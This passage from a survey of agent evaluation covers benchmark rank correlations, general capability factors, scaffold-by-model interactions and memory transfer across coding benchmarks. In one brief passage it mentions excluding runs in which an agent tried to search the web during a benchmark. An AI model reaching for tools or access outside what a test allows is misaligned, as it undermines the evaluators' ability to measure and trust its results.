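Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For software repair and web tasks, the ranks differ by 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, so Σd² is 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. ρ is also 0.7 for the other two pairs of benchmarks.

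Ranks ignore the size of the scores, which can be an advantage because benchmarks saturate at different times, but can also hide large differences in scores. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 30 agent benchmarks and scored the same runs on a set of legal tasks in two ways. Agents passed every check in only 0.2% of runs, but passed 29% of individual checks on average. The two scoring rules still ranked the agents almost identically, with a correlation of 0.975.

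Principal component analysis finds weighted sums of the columns that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Each component's size is an eigenvalue of the table of correlations, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks. If each pair of three benchmarks has correlation r, the component that weights them equally has an eigenvalue of 1 + 2r. In the example this is 2.4, so the first component accounts for 2.4/3 = 80% of the variation.

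A single dimension therefore explains most of the variation in the table, even though a different model leads each benchmark. The correlations are positive only because models D and E rank lowest on every benchmark. Without them, Σd² is still 6 but n falls from 5 to 3, so all three correlations drop from 0.7 to −0.5.

Factor analysis is similar, but it separates the variation a benchmark shares with the others from the variation specific to that benchmark, including noise. Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many dimensions to keep. This method keeps a dimension only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce.

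### Evidence for a general factor

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in its summary but 15 in its description of the method.

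A factor analysis with many more models gave a similar result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used the testing company Artificial Analysis's scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis retained one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark correlated with this factor at more than 0.76, so the factor accounted for at least 58% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. The creativity tests in *AGC-Bench* also share a dominant general factor.

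This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Few models have been tested on all of them, so the index estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on more than one. A model gets a higher value for doing well on harder benchmarks. The index can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if the benchmarks that suited the old model are now saturated. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

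The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, but a correlation is expected because Epoch AI builds the index from their scores. Krsteski and colleagues provide a better check. They estimated each model's general ability from the agent results in their collection, and across 74 models the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the index. Some of this correlation comes from overlap between the two sets of benchmarks, which both include SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer.

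### Evidence for further dimensions

Benchmark scores can have a dominant first dimension and still vary along others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component captured about half of the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. On the second component, agent tasks had positive weights, such as office work in a simulated company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). Weights were negative for VideoMME, a test of video understanding (−0.35), and for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (−0.26).

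The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Epoch AI therefore calls it "Claudiness" and suggests that it reflects Anthropic's focus on coding agents. The component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and it is based on models from 2024 and 2025, so it may not fit current ones. It is still relevant here because it separates agent tasks from video tasks, so two models with the same general score could differ noticeably in how well they handle each.

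*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker links between general and agent benchmarks. It compared about a dozen models on five general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding and on four agent benchmarks, and most of the correlations were negative. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on school mathematics problems but was among the best at repairing software.

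These results don't show that general ability is irrelevant to agents. Most of the models scored between 80 and 90 on the knowledge and mathematics tests, so there was little variation to produce a positive correlation, as with models A, B and C in the example. Qin and colleagues also took the general scores from base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and the agent scores from the finished versions. The training in between could have changed how the models ranked. Some scores were also missing, so each correlation was calculated from a different set of models.

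Simple questions can predict agent scores well if researchers choose the right ones. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) started with almost 60,000 short questions from 19 benchmarks that need no agent. For each of four agent benchmarks, they selected the questions whose results best tracked the agent scores of 13 models, then predicted the score of a 14th, leaving out each model in turn. The predictions missed by less than four points on average and put about 85% of pairs of models in the right order. Qin and colleagues similarly turned real agent tasks into multiple-choice and completion questions, which tracked SWE-bench Verified much more closely than the general tests did.

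In *AgentVQA* (2026), chart-reading scores were a poor guide to performance on visual agent tasks, although both involve images. The paper compares its ranking of models on visual agent questions with their rankings on three general tests. The correlation was 0.67 with MMMU-Pro, which tests reasoning about images, 0.59 with a science test and only 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro, which tests chart reading. Results on AgentVQA's spatial planning questions correlated much more strongly with an interactive benchmark of physical tasks, at 0.90 across 12 models.

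Haznitrama and colleagues found an even weaker correlation. They tested up to ten models on a picture version of Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve finding the missing piece of a pattern. Scores had a correlation of 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. The true correlation could be much higher, since the sample was so small, but the result illustrates that a general factor describes only the benchmarks used to calculate it.

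### Structural and predictive tests

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything beyond general ability. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 548 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Of these, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic": GDPval (tasks from many occupations), Terminal-Bench (agents working at a command line) and two versions of τ-bench.

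In the structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Parallel analysis kept only one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed, but the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57.

In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Zhu compared predictions based on each model's average score with predictions based on three factors.

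| Predictor | Variance explained | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.1% | 0.474 |
| Three factors | 80.8% | 0.433 |

The three factors had lower squared error, and the 95% interval for the reduction excluded zero. The scores therefore contain information that is lost in a single average, even though the structural test found only one factor.

The tests disagree mainly because they have different thresholds. A second factor must explain more shared variation than chance would produce in a table of 96 rows, while a much smaller pattern can reliably improve a prediction. The improvement also depends on the prediction method. It held for methods that use weighted sums, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

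The result also doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure something distinct. On average, the three factors improved predictions slightly more for the other eight benchmarks than for the economic ones. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors, so some of the gain may have come from using agent tests to predict another agent test. The average score is a good first guide for choosing a model, and the individual scores add a little information.

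### Release dates, missing scores and small samples

Newer models score higher than older ones on almost everything, which raises the correlation between any two benchmarks when the scores cover a long period. In the collection by Krsteski and colleagues, the best available results improved between 2024 and 2026 in all five groups of tasks, reaching 97% for function calling but only 57% for office workflows. If models from both years are included, scores will correlate strongly between these groups, even if the newest models rank differently on each.

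Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting from each score the part predicted by release date alone. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop includes zero and extends to more than twice the estimate, so its size is uncertain. The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because of better training. It is most useful for someone choosing between models released at about the same time.

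Another way to reduce the effect is to analyse each period separately. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this for four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component captured 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024. Krakauer suggests that models became more specialised when developers began training them to reason at length. However, the earlier group had eight models and the later one only four. With four models there are at most three components, so the first would capture at least a third of the variance whatever the scores were.

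Model size can have the same effect as release date. Kearns (2025) analysed open models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for size. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains only part of the correlation.

Small samples can produce strong correlations by chance. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two safety benchmarks for agents and found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

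Missing scores are another problem because developers and testers choose which benchmarks to run. Epoch AI filled the gaps in its component analysis with estimates based on the five most similar entries in the data. This keeps more models in the analysis but may make the scores look more orderly than they are. Zhu used only models with complete scores, which avoids estimation but leaves out most of the leaderboard.

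Zhu left MMMU-Pro, the only multimodal benchmark, out of the main analysis because including it would have cut the sample from 96 to at most 66. The factor analysis of ten benchmarks by Haznitrama and colleagues doesn't include it either. Both analyses use data from Artificial Analysis, so their similar figures of about 75% don't independently confirm each other. The figures are evidence of a general factor in mostly text-based tests, but they don't show how well it extends to images, video or design.

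### How scaffolds change the rankings

Most of these analyses treat a score as a property of the model, although an agent's score also depends on its scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) uses about 30,000 runs on 22 agent benchmarks to estimate how much of the variation in scores came from the model, the scaffold, the task and combinations of these. It then calculates reliability, which is 1 if a ranking would stay the same under new conditions and 0 if it is all noise.

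Rankings of complete agents, each a fixed model with a fixed scaffold, had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84. A leaderboard can therefore rank agents very reliably but models much less reliably, because some models gain more from a particular scaffold than others do.

More tasks don't solve this. If a benchmark had infinitely many tasks, the reliability of its ranking of models would be:

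reliability = M / (M + S/k)

Here M is the variance between models, S is the variance from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and k is the number of scaffolds. If S equals M and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 0.67. In the data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. For ranking models across varied agent tasks, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would help more, raising projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

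A memory method is part of the scaffold, so if scaffolds help some models more than others, a memory method may too. A table with one score per model can't show this.

### From differences between models to effects of a method

Scores could rise together for two broad reasons, which Epoch AI describes as the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability drives performance on all the tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, and regards the heavy spending on training environments for particular industries as possibly stronger evidence.

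The difference matters to anyone who improves an agent on one benchmark. If the correlation is deep, a gain in the shared ability would also raise scores on the other benchmark, whereas if it is contingent, the gain could be limited to the first, even if the two had always ranked models in the same order.

Even if a shared ability explains why scores on two benchmarks correlate, a memory method might not affect that ability. Suppose ten models take a web benchmark and a chart-reading benchmark. The weakest scores 30% on web tasks and 40% on charts, and each subsequent model scores five points higher on web tasks and four points higher on charts. Both benchmarks rank the models identically, so their rank correlation (ρ) is 1. A developer then gives all ten models a memory of past web tasks.

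| Model | Web, without memory | Web, with memory | Charts, without memory | Charts, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 30% | 36% | 40% | 36% |
| Fifth from bottom | 50% | 56% | 56% | 52% |
| Strongest | 75% | 81% | 76% | 72% |

The memory raises every model's score by six points on web tasks and lowers it by four on charts. The order of the models doesn't change on either benchmark, so ρ is still 1. Adding a constant to a column doesn't change its correlations, so no correlation calculated from these columns can show that the method has a transfer gain of −4 points.

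Conversely, two benchmarks might rank models in unrelated orders, yet a scaffold that stops agents from running out of time could raise scores on both. Correlations across models therefore can't establish or rule out a general gain.

Similarly, the questions that Song and colleagues selected forecast agent scores well, but training a model to answer them would not necessarily make it a better agent. Among schoolchildren, height predicts reading ability because both increase with age, but reading lessons don't make a child taller.

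A more relevant table would have a row for each method and a column for each benchmark. Each cell would show how much the method improved an agent's score over the same agent without it. If methods that helped on web tasks usually also helped on charts, the gains in those two columns would correlate. Such a correlation would mean little unless researchers had tested many methods on the same agents.

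If two benchmarks rank models almost identically, a leaderboard can drop one to save money without losing much information. A developer testing a memory method should be more cautious about dropping one. In the example, dropping the chart benchmark would not change the ranking of the ten models, but it would remove the only evidence that the memory did any harm.

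## The same agent run unchanged on several benchmarks

Running one agent on several benchmarks gives more direct evidence of generalisation than correlations across models, because researchers can change one part of the agent, such as the scaffold, and see which scores change. Such studies are difficult because most benchmarks are designed for a purpose-built agent.

### Incompatible prompts and connections

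τ-bench sends the agent messages from a customer and expects replies or tool calls. WebArena expects clicks, scrolling and typing. Terminal-Bench expects typed commands. As *Ready For General Agents?* points out, an agent built for chat cannot click a button, and a browsing agent cannot answer a customer.

The instructions are just as hard to reuse. SWE-bench supplies a bug report but no standard explanation of how to submit a repair or how the verifier will check it, so each developer has to write their own. τ-bench has instructions, but some important ones appear only in the prompt for its example agent. They are mixed with rules that suit only that kind of agent, such as never sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn.

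A benchmark's instructions can also conflict with the scaffold's. AssistantBench, which tests web research, tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that told agents to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models then submitted an explanation of why they had found nothing, which lowered their scores.

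A developer could avoid these conflicts by rewriting the agent's prompts for each benchmark, but the scores would then no longer come from one unchanged agent. Rewriting can also add knowledge of the tasks, as STeP's rule for Reddit addresses did.

*General Agent Evaluation* (Bandel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), from IBM Research, uses a common protocol instead. The protocol describes each benchmark in three parts: the task, the context the agent needs and the actions it may take. Somebody still has to write a description for each benchmark, but every agent then uses the same one.

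### A retail task in Exgentic

The team's software, Exgentic, connects agents to benchmarks through this protocol. A product return like Mei Davis's would go through it as follows:

1. The researcher chooses the retail desk of τ²-bench, a scaffold, a backbone model and a second model to play the customer.
2. Exgentic installs the benchmark if necessary and opens a session, in which the benchmark and the agent run as separate services.
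3. The agent receives the task (help the customer), the context (the shop's policy) and the actions (for example, look up an order, file a return or send a message).
4. These arrive in the form the agent normally uses. Smolagent, which acts by writing code, gets the actions as Python functions, while a ReAct agent gets them as tool calls. Claude Code gets them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools.
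5. The agent chooses an action, the benchmark carries it out and returns the result, and Exgentic logs both. This repeats until the session ends, with a default limit of 100 steps.
6. The benchmark scores the result by its own rules, and Exgentic records the score and the cost in a common format.

To test the same agent on software repair, the researcher specifies a different benchmark name and leaves the agent's code and prompts unchanged. However, translation into the protocol can affect scores. *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, the project's public account of its results, gives this as one reason its scores may differ from those on a benchmark's own leaderboard. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing agents within Exgentic.

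### Crossing scaffolds, models and benchmarks

Bandel and colleagues tested every combination of five scaffolds, five backbone models and six benchmarks, 150 in all. This full factorial design separates effects that an ordinary leaderboard mixes together. In the following invented example, a developer adds a planning step to a plain scaffold and tests both versions with two models.

| Model | Scaffold | Customer service | Coding |
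|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plain | 50% | 40% |
| A | Planning | 60% | 42% |
| B | Plain | 60% | 60% |
| B | Planning | 70% | 54% |

Suppose a leaderboard listed only model A with the plain scaffold, averaging 45%, and model B with planning, averaging 62%. Readers couldn't tell how much of the 17-point gap came from planning. With all eight scores, they could see that, on average, switching from model A to model B adds 13 points and planning adds four.

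Even the four-point average is misleading. Planning adds ten points in customer service with either model. In coding, it adds two points for model A and costs model B six. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction, and they break each score down like this:

score = overall average + M + S + B + MS + MB + SB + MSB

M, S and B are the average effects of the model, the scaffold and the benchmark, and the combined letters are the interactions between them. A scaffold that helps about equally on every benchmark has a large S and a small SB. The last term, MSB, cannot be separated from random variation unless researchers run each combination more than once.

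In the latest version of the study, changing the scaffold moved a model's result by up to 12 percentage points, but the choice of model mattered more overall. An earlier version, which tested only three models, all closed-source, reported a scaffold effect of up to 11 points and found that the choice of model explained 85 times as much variance as the scaffold. A scaffold can have a large effect on one model and still explain little of the overall variance if it does little for another model, because such differences partly cancel in its average effect. The relative importance of the model also depends on which models are tested, since including a very weak one would increase it.

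*The Open Agent Leaderboard* gives these averages for Claude Opus 4.5 over the six benchmarks:

| Scaffold | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | 73% | $8.54 |
| Claude Code | 67% | $8.03 |
| Smolagent | 66% | $4.39 |
| ReAct with a tool shortlist | 62% | $3.78 |

Gemini 3 Pro also reached 62% with the last scaffold, at $0.66 per task.

These scaffolds differ in many ways at once, so the table can't show which part of OpenAI Solo accounts for its lead. The effect of the tool shortlist is easier to judge, because the study includes ReAct both with and without it. The shortlist picks out the tools relevant to a task so the agent doesn't have to search through all of them. It improved results for all the models tested and made some otherwise failing combinations usable. This is good evidence that the benefit carries over between models, but the results are averaged over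 six benchmarks, so the shortlist could still have made performance worse on one of them.

A scaffold that works well with one model can fail badly with another. The two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, did well in some combinations of scaffold and benchmark but trailed the closed models by 18 to 29 points on average. Unlike the closed models, they consistently did very badly with particular scaffolds or on particular benchmarks. A developer who tests a scaffold change only with Claude would miss such failures.

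### What the six benchmarks leave out

The six benchmarks cover coding, customer service, technical support, personal assistance and research. This is mostly office and software work, with no design, video editing or laboratory data, so an agent that does well on all six may still misread images or make ugly posters. The settings are "unfamiliar" only in that nobody customised the agent for them. A backbone model may still have seen the problems in one of the six, SWE-bench Verified, during training.

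*OmniaBench* (2026), from Huawei and Peking University, covers far more subjects, with 90 broad domains and 354 narrower ones drawn from app stores, product documents and descriptions of industries. Its simulated environments have an average of about 65 tools each. The best overall scores were 58.5 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 57.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

*OmniaBench* has 1,431 tasks spread over 354 domains, or about four per domain, which is too few to show that an agent is weak in any one of them. In every environment, the agent acts through the same kind of tool interface, including for file handling and code. It can therefore work on hundreds of subjects without adapting to a new way of acting, which it would have to do if it moved from τ-bench to WebArena.

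### Specialised and general scaffolds in HAL

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) has a less regular design than *General Agent Evaluation*. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. For most benchmarks, they used only scaffolds from earlier work on the same kind of task. They also built a generalist scaffold, with the same general-purpose prompts and tools throughout, and used it on three benchmarks.

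Two of the three benchmarks allowed a comparison between the generalist agent and a specialised scaffold running the same models. CORE-Agent, designed for reproducing scientific papers, did better than the generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard. SWE-Agent, designed for software repair, did better in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

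Kapoor and colleagues had to drop the third comparison, on τ-bench's airline tasks, because they found while checking the logs that the specialised scaffold's prompt contained examples from the benchmark. Without that check, any gain from the leak could have been credited to good scaffold design.

A specialised scaffold therefore usually helps on the benchmark it was designed for. HAL can't show whether it also helps on others, because nobody ran CORE-Agent on software repairs or SWE-Agent on scientific papers.

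The penalty for generality also depends on which general scaffold researchers use. According to *Ready For General Agents?*, SWE-Agent solved 67% of SWE-bench with Claude 4 Sonnet, and a much simpler general-purpose version solved 65% for about a seventh of the cost. In the earlier version of *General Agent Evaluation*, the best general agent matched or beat the best published score by a specialised agent on more than half of the benchmarks. But that comparison doesn't hold the model fixed, so a newer model could make up for a weaker scaffold.

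HAL provides evidence that how well a scaffold works depends on the model. On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. Running the whole benchmark cost $171 for GPT-5 with SeeAct and $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use, although their accuracy differed by only two points.

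Hardy and colleagues used a larger set of HAL results and a second collection to estimate how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their estimates range from 0.15 to 0.85 depending on the benchmark. Some of the data are sparse. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, HAL has 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 of the 26 possible combinations, so only one model ran with both. A full factorial design, which runs every model with every scaffold, avoids such gaps, but its cost rises quickly as models and scaffolds are added.

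### Tools from several domains at once

Even when an agent runs unchanged on several benchmarks, it usually has only the tools for the current one. In practice, someone who gives an assistant access to a browser, a code editor and a customer database will probably leave all three connected. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models under both conditions. Their General AgentBench contains 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks, and each model ran first with only the tools for the task's own benchmark and then with the tools from all seven.

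The table averages the ten models' scores and gives equal weight to each benchmark within a domain.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Own tools only | All tools | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | BrowseComp, WebVoyager | 30.1 | 28.2 | 6% |
| Coding | SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench | 32.3 | 25.5 | 21% |
| Reasoning | MathHay | 49.0 | 38.7 | 21% |
| Tool use | τ²-bench, MCP-Bench | 64.3 | 52.5 | 18% |

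Every model did worse overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 7% of its average score, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 31%. GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 shrank from 12.5 points to about two, so a comparison on separate benchmarks would have greatly overstated its advantage as a general assistant. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less of their score.

Search scores fell least because four of the ten models improved on at least one of the two search benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, rose from 45.0% to 56.9% on WebVoyager. The models that improved used tools meant for other tasks. In one run, an agent looking for a language model that classifies sentiment used a tool that searches a model library directly, and found details that ordinary web search had missed.

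Li and colleagues suggest that the losses occur either because agents choose the wrong tools or because the long list of tools makes it harder for them to use the rest of their input. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 40% of the calls on τ²-bench and 50% on WebVoyager went to tools from other domains, which suggests that it was choosing the wrong tools. On SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and MCP-Bench, the share was below 10%, so they consider the longer input a more plausible cause there.

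The second explanation has weak support. When Li and colleagues cut the tool list from 42,000 tokens to 24,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on tool-use tasks barely changed, from 34.8% to 35.5%. The shortest list also left out tools that no successful run had used, which might have been expected to reduce confusion too. They tested only one model in one domain, so the result doesn't rule out either explanation elsewhere. But it leaves some large losses unexplained, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 61.3% to 24.0% on MathHay, which involves calculations from long documents and has no tools of its own.

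A scaffold improvement measured with one benchmark's tools could therefore shrink or disappear when the agent has other tools. The tool shortlist in *General Agent Evaluation* addresses this problem, and it worked with every model, which suggests that long tool lists cause avoidable failures.

### More reasoning and longer runs

Letting an agent think for longer does not always make it more accurate, even though the change isn't specific to any benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The paper's abstract describes this as a reduction in most runs, which overstates the result because the 21 include ties.

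Many of these differences may also be due to chance. Four of the nine benchmarks have 50 tasks or fewer, so one task can move a score by two or three points. For the Claude models, "high" effort meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens.

Li and colleagues tested longer runs instead. Whenever an agent tried to stop before it had filled a set context budget, they told it to continue. On search tasks, Qwen3-235B rose from 5% at 64,000 tokens to 20% at 112,000, then slipped to 18% at 128,000. On tool-use tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 49% to 30% between the smallest and largest budgets. Some agents solved a problem in the shorter run but failed it in the longer one, partly because each run started afresh and results vary between attempts. Still, a developer who chose the best budget for search could make the same agent worse at using tools.

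### One changed instruction in three environments

Rodionov studied a much smaller change to a scaffold. The agent uses OpenAI's Codex, and a simple control program restarts it if it stops before the task is over. In the original version, the prompt tells the agent to continue until the task is complete. The new version, called Stop-and-report, tells it to continue while it "can proceed confidently" and otherwise to stop and report the problem.

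The control program resumes the conversation without anyone reading the report. It reminds the agent of its goal and suggests checking the environment's description again if that would help. The original agent gets the same reminder if it stops early, but its instructions don't encourage it to stop early.

Rodionov developed the new instruction on ARC-AGI-3, then tested both the original and new instructions on that benchmark, 106 text mazes from AGI Maze and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The code, prompts and tools stayed the same in all three environments. Most results are averages of three complete runs, but a few are averages of two because Rodionov excluded runs in which an agent had tried to search the web. Each cell gives the score with the original instruction, then the score with the new one.

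| Model and reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-3 | AGI Maze | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 → 34.9 | 50.9 → 51.6 | 79.4 → 80.3 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 → 52.4 | 63.3 → 66.7 | 82.8 → 83.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 → 77.3 | 60.4 → 63.3 | 84.3 → 86.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 → 91.0 | 69.4 → 71.9 | 86.9 → 85.4 |

The average gain is 4.3 points on ARC-AGI-3, 2.4 on the mazes and 0.7 on Terminal-Bench. The ARC-AGI-3 gain is held-in, while the maze gain is a transfer gain because Rodionov did not use the maze results to choose the instruction. The Terminal-Bench gain is less than one task out of 89, which is weak evidence of a benefit. The scales also differ, since the two games reward finishing in few actions while Terminal-Bench counts tasks solved. The instruction seems to help in a second, similar environment, but there is little sign that it helps with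 practical computer work.

A good way to test a scaffold change is to develop it in one environment, leave everything else fixed, and report results and costs separately for each of the other environments, as was done here. Stop-and-report's costs were 2% to 52% higher on ARC-AGI-3 and about 7% to 40% higher on the mazes, so the agent may have benefited from pausing to reconsider or simply from doing more reasoning. A comparison at equal cost would help separate the two.

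The table also qualifies HAL's result on reasoning effort. With the original instruction, more reasoning effort raised both models' scores in all three environments. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 18.8 points on ARC-AGI-3, 9.0 on the mazes and 2.6 on Terminal-Bench. Both models are newer than HAL's and may make better use of extra reasoning.

A specialised scaffold still did better on ARC-AGI-3, scoring 97.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. It sorts the agent's observations by level and attempt, requires the agent to keep a written account of how the game works, and restarts lost games automatically, but it contains no extra rules or solutions for the games. Rodionov added a version of the automatic restart to Stop-and-report and closed between 34% and 60% of the gap, although the agent's instructions already explained when to restart. Automatic restarts would not help on Terminal-Bench, which has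 no games to restart.

In a separate experiment, Rodionov tested whether practice helps by having the agent solve seven tutorial mazes with open maps before each target maze. The agent stayed in the same conversation, so it could use what it had learned. With the original instruction, practice lowered GPT-5.5's scores by 4.2 points at high effort and 5.0 at extra high. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.3 points at extra high effort but lost 1.3 at maximum. The largest change was a loss of 8.5 points, for GPT-5.5 with Stop-and-report at extra high effort. The tutorials used the same kind of maze as the test, so even closely related experience can cause negative transfer.

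## Memory built on some benchmarks and tested on others

Rodionov found that practice on tutorial mazes lowered GPT-5.5's scores on other mazes of the same kind, so experience from one benchmark may well be useless or harmful on another. The direct test is to collect memories on some benchmarks, then run the same agent on a different one with and without them. Kim and colleagues did this with coding agents and reported an average gain of 3.7 points for GPT-5-mini. The size of that gain depends on how the benchmarks are weighted, and for some kinds of memory the weighting also determines whether the average is a gain or a loss.

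### Six coding benchmarks, one scaffold

The six benchmarks involve quite different programming work: LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2, ReplicationBench (which uses astrophysics papers), Aider Polyglot (a set of short, self-contained problems) and MLGym-Bench (in which the agent improves machine-learning models). The agent uses the same simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, on all six.

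To test memory on SWE-bench Verified, for example, Kim and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. The agent attempted the tasks of all six benchmarks without memory.
2. A language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.
3. The system stored each attempt in four formats: trajectory, workflow, summary and insight. The model that wrote the last three had different instructions for successes and failures, so a failed attempt could become a warning.
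4. The researchers removed every memory that came from SWE-bench Verified.
5. For each new task, the model wrote a plan of four or five sentences. The system turned the plan and the stored memories into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and picked the three memories closest to the plan.
6. The agent received these three memories in its instructions and attempted the task three times. The task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

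In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini was the agent, the judge and the writer of the memories. The table shows how many tasks the agent solved. The paper gives percentages, but the counts in the table match them and reproduce the paper's averages.

| Benchmark | Tasks | No memory | Trajectories | Workflows | Summaries | Insights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 100 | 91 | 94 | 92 | 93 | 93 |
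| Aider Polyglot | 100 | 47 | 49 | 47 | 46 | 47 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 73 | 77 | 77 | 76 | 77 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 28 | 24 | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| ReplicationBench | 90 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| MLGym-Bench | 12 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 491 | 257 | 262 | 264 | 268 | 275 |

Insights helped GPT-5-mini solve 18 more of the 491 tasks (3.7%). With insights from its own earlier runs, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 13 more tasks than without memory, and Qwen3-Coder solved nine more. The gains came from different benchmarks. ReplicationBench accounted for seven of GPT-5-mini's extra tasks, but only one of DeepSeek's and none of Qwen3-Coder's.

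The benefit is likely to be smaller for someone who runs the agent only once per task. GPT-5-mini's success rate, averaged over single attempts, rose by 1.9 points, from 43.5% to 45.4%.

Kim and colleagues also compared their insights with two existing memory methods on 290 tasks from three of the benchmarks. The agent solved 174 tasks without memory, 179 with ReasoningBank, 182 with Agent KB and 187 with the insights from other coding benchmarks. In this test, ReasoningBank used only memories from the benchmark being tested. Agent KB, which keeps one store for several kinds of task, used 5,899 memories from general reasoning, while the store of insights held 431.

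Memories from elsewhere therefore did at least as well as memories from the same benchmark. But the three methods also write and select memories differently, so the comparison can't show the effect of the source alone. Agent KB's results were also uneven. It raised the number of solved tasks on ReplicationBench from 10 to 18, the best of the three methods, but lowered it on SWE-bench Verified from 73 to 72.

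### Habits that carry over

Insights transferred best, followed by summaries, workflows and trajectories. Kim and colleagues think the more abstract formats transferred better because details from the original task can distract the agent on a new one.

In one example, an agent working on the web framework Django received an insight from LiveCodeBench that recommended writing a few quick tests to check a fix. With this insight, the agent solved a task it had failed without memory. The advice may have helped, but the agent also edited a different file this time, which advice about testing does not obviously explain.

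The researchers collected the tasks that GPT-5-mini failed without memory but solved with insights, and had GPT-5 classify how the memory had helped. Algorithmic strategies, such as a suitable formula or data structure, made up only 5.5% of the contributions. Most of the rest were working habits: inspecting files before editing them, making small changes, writing a test if none exists, and following the required output format.

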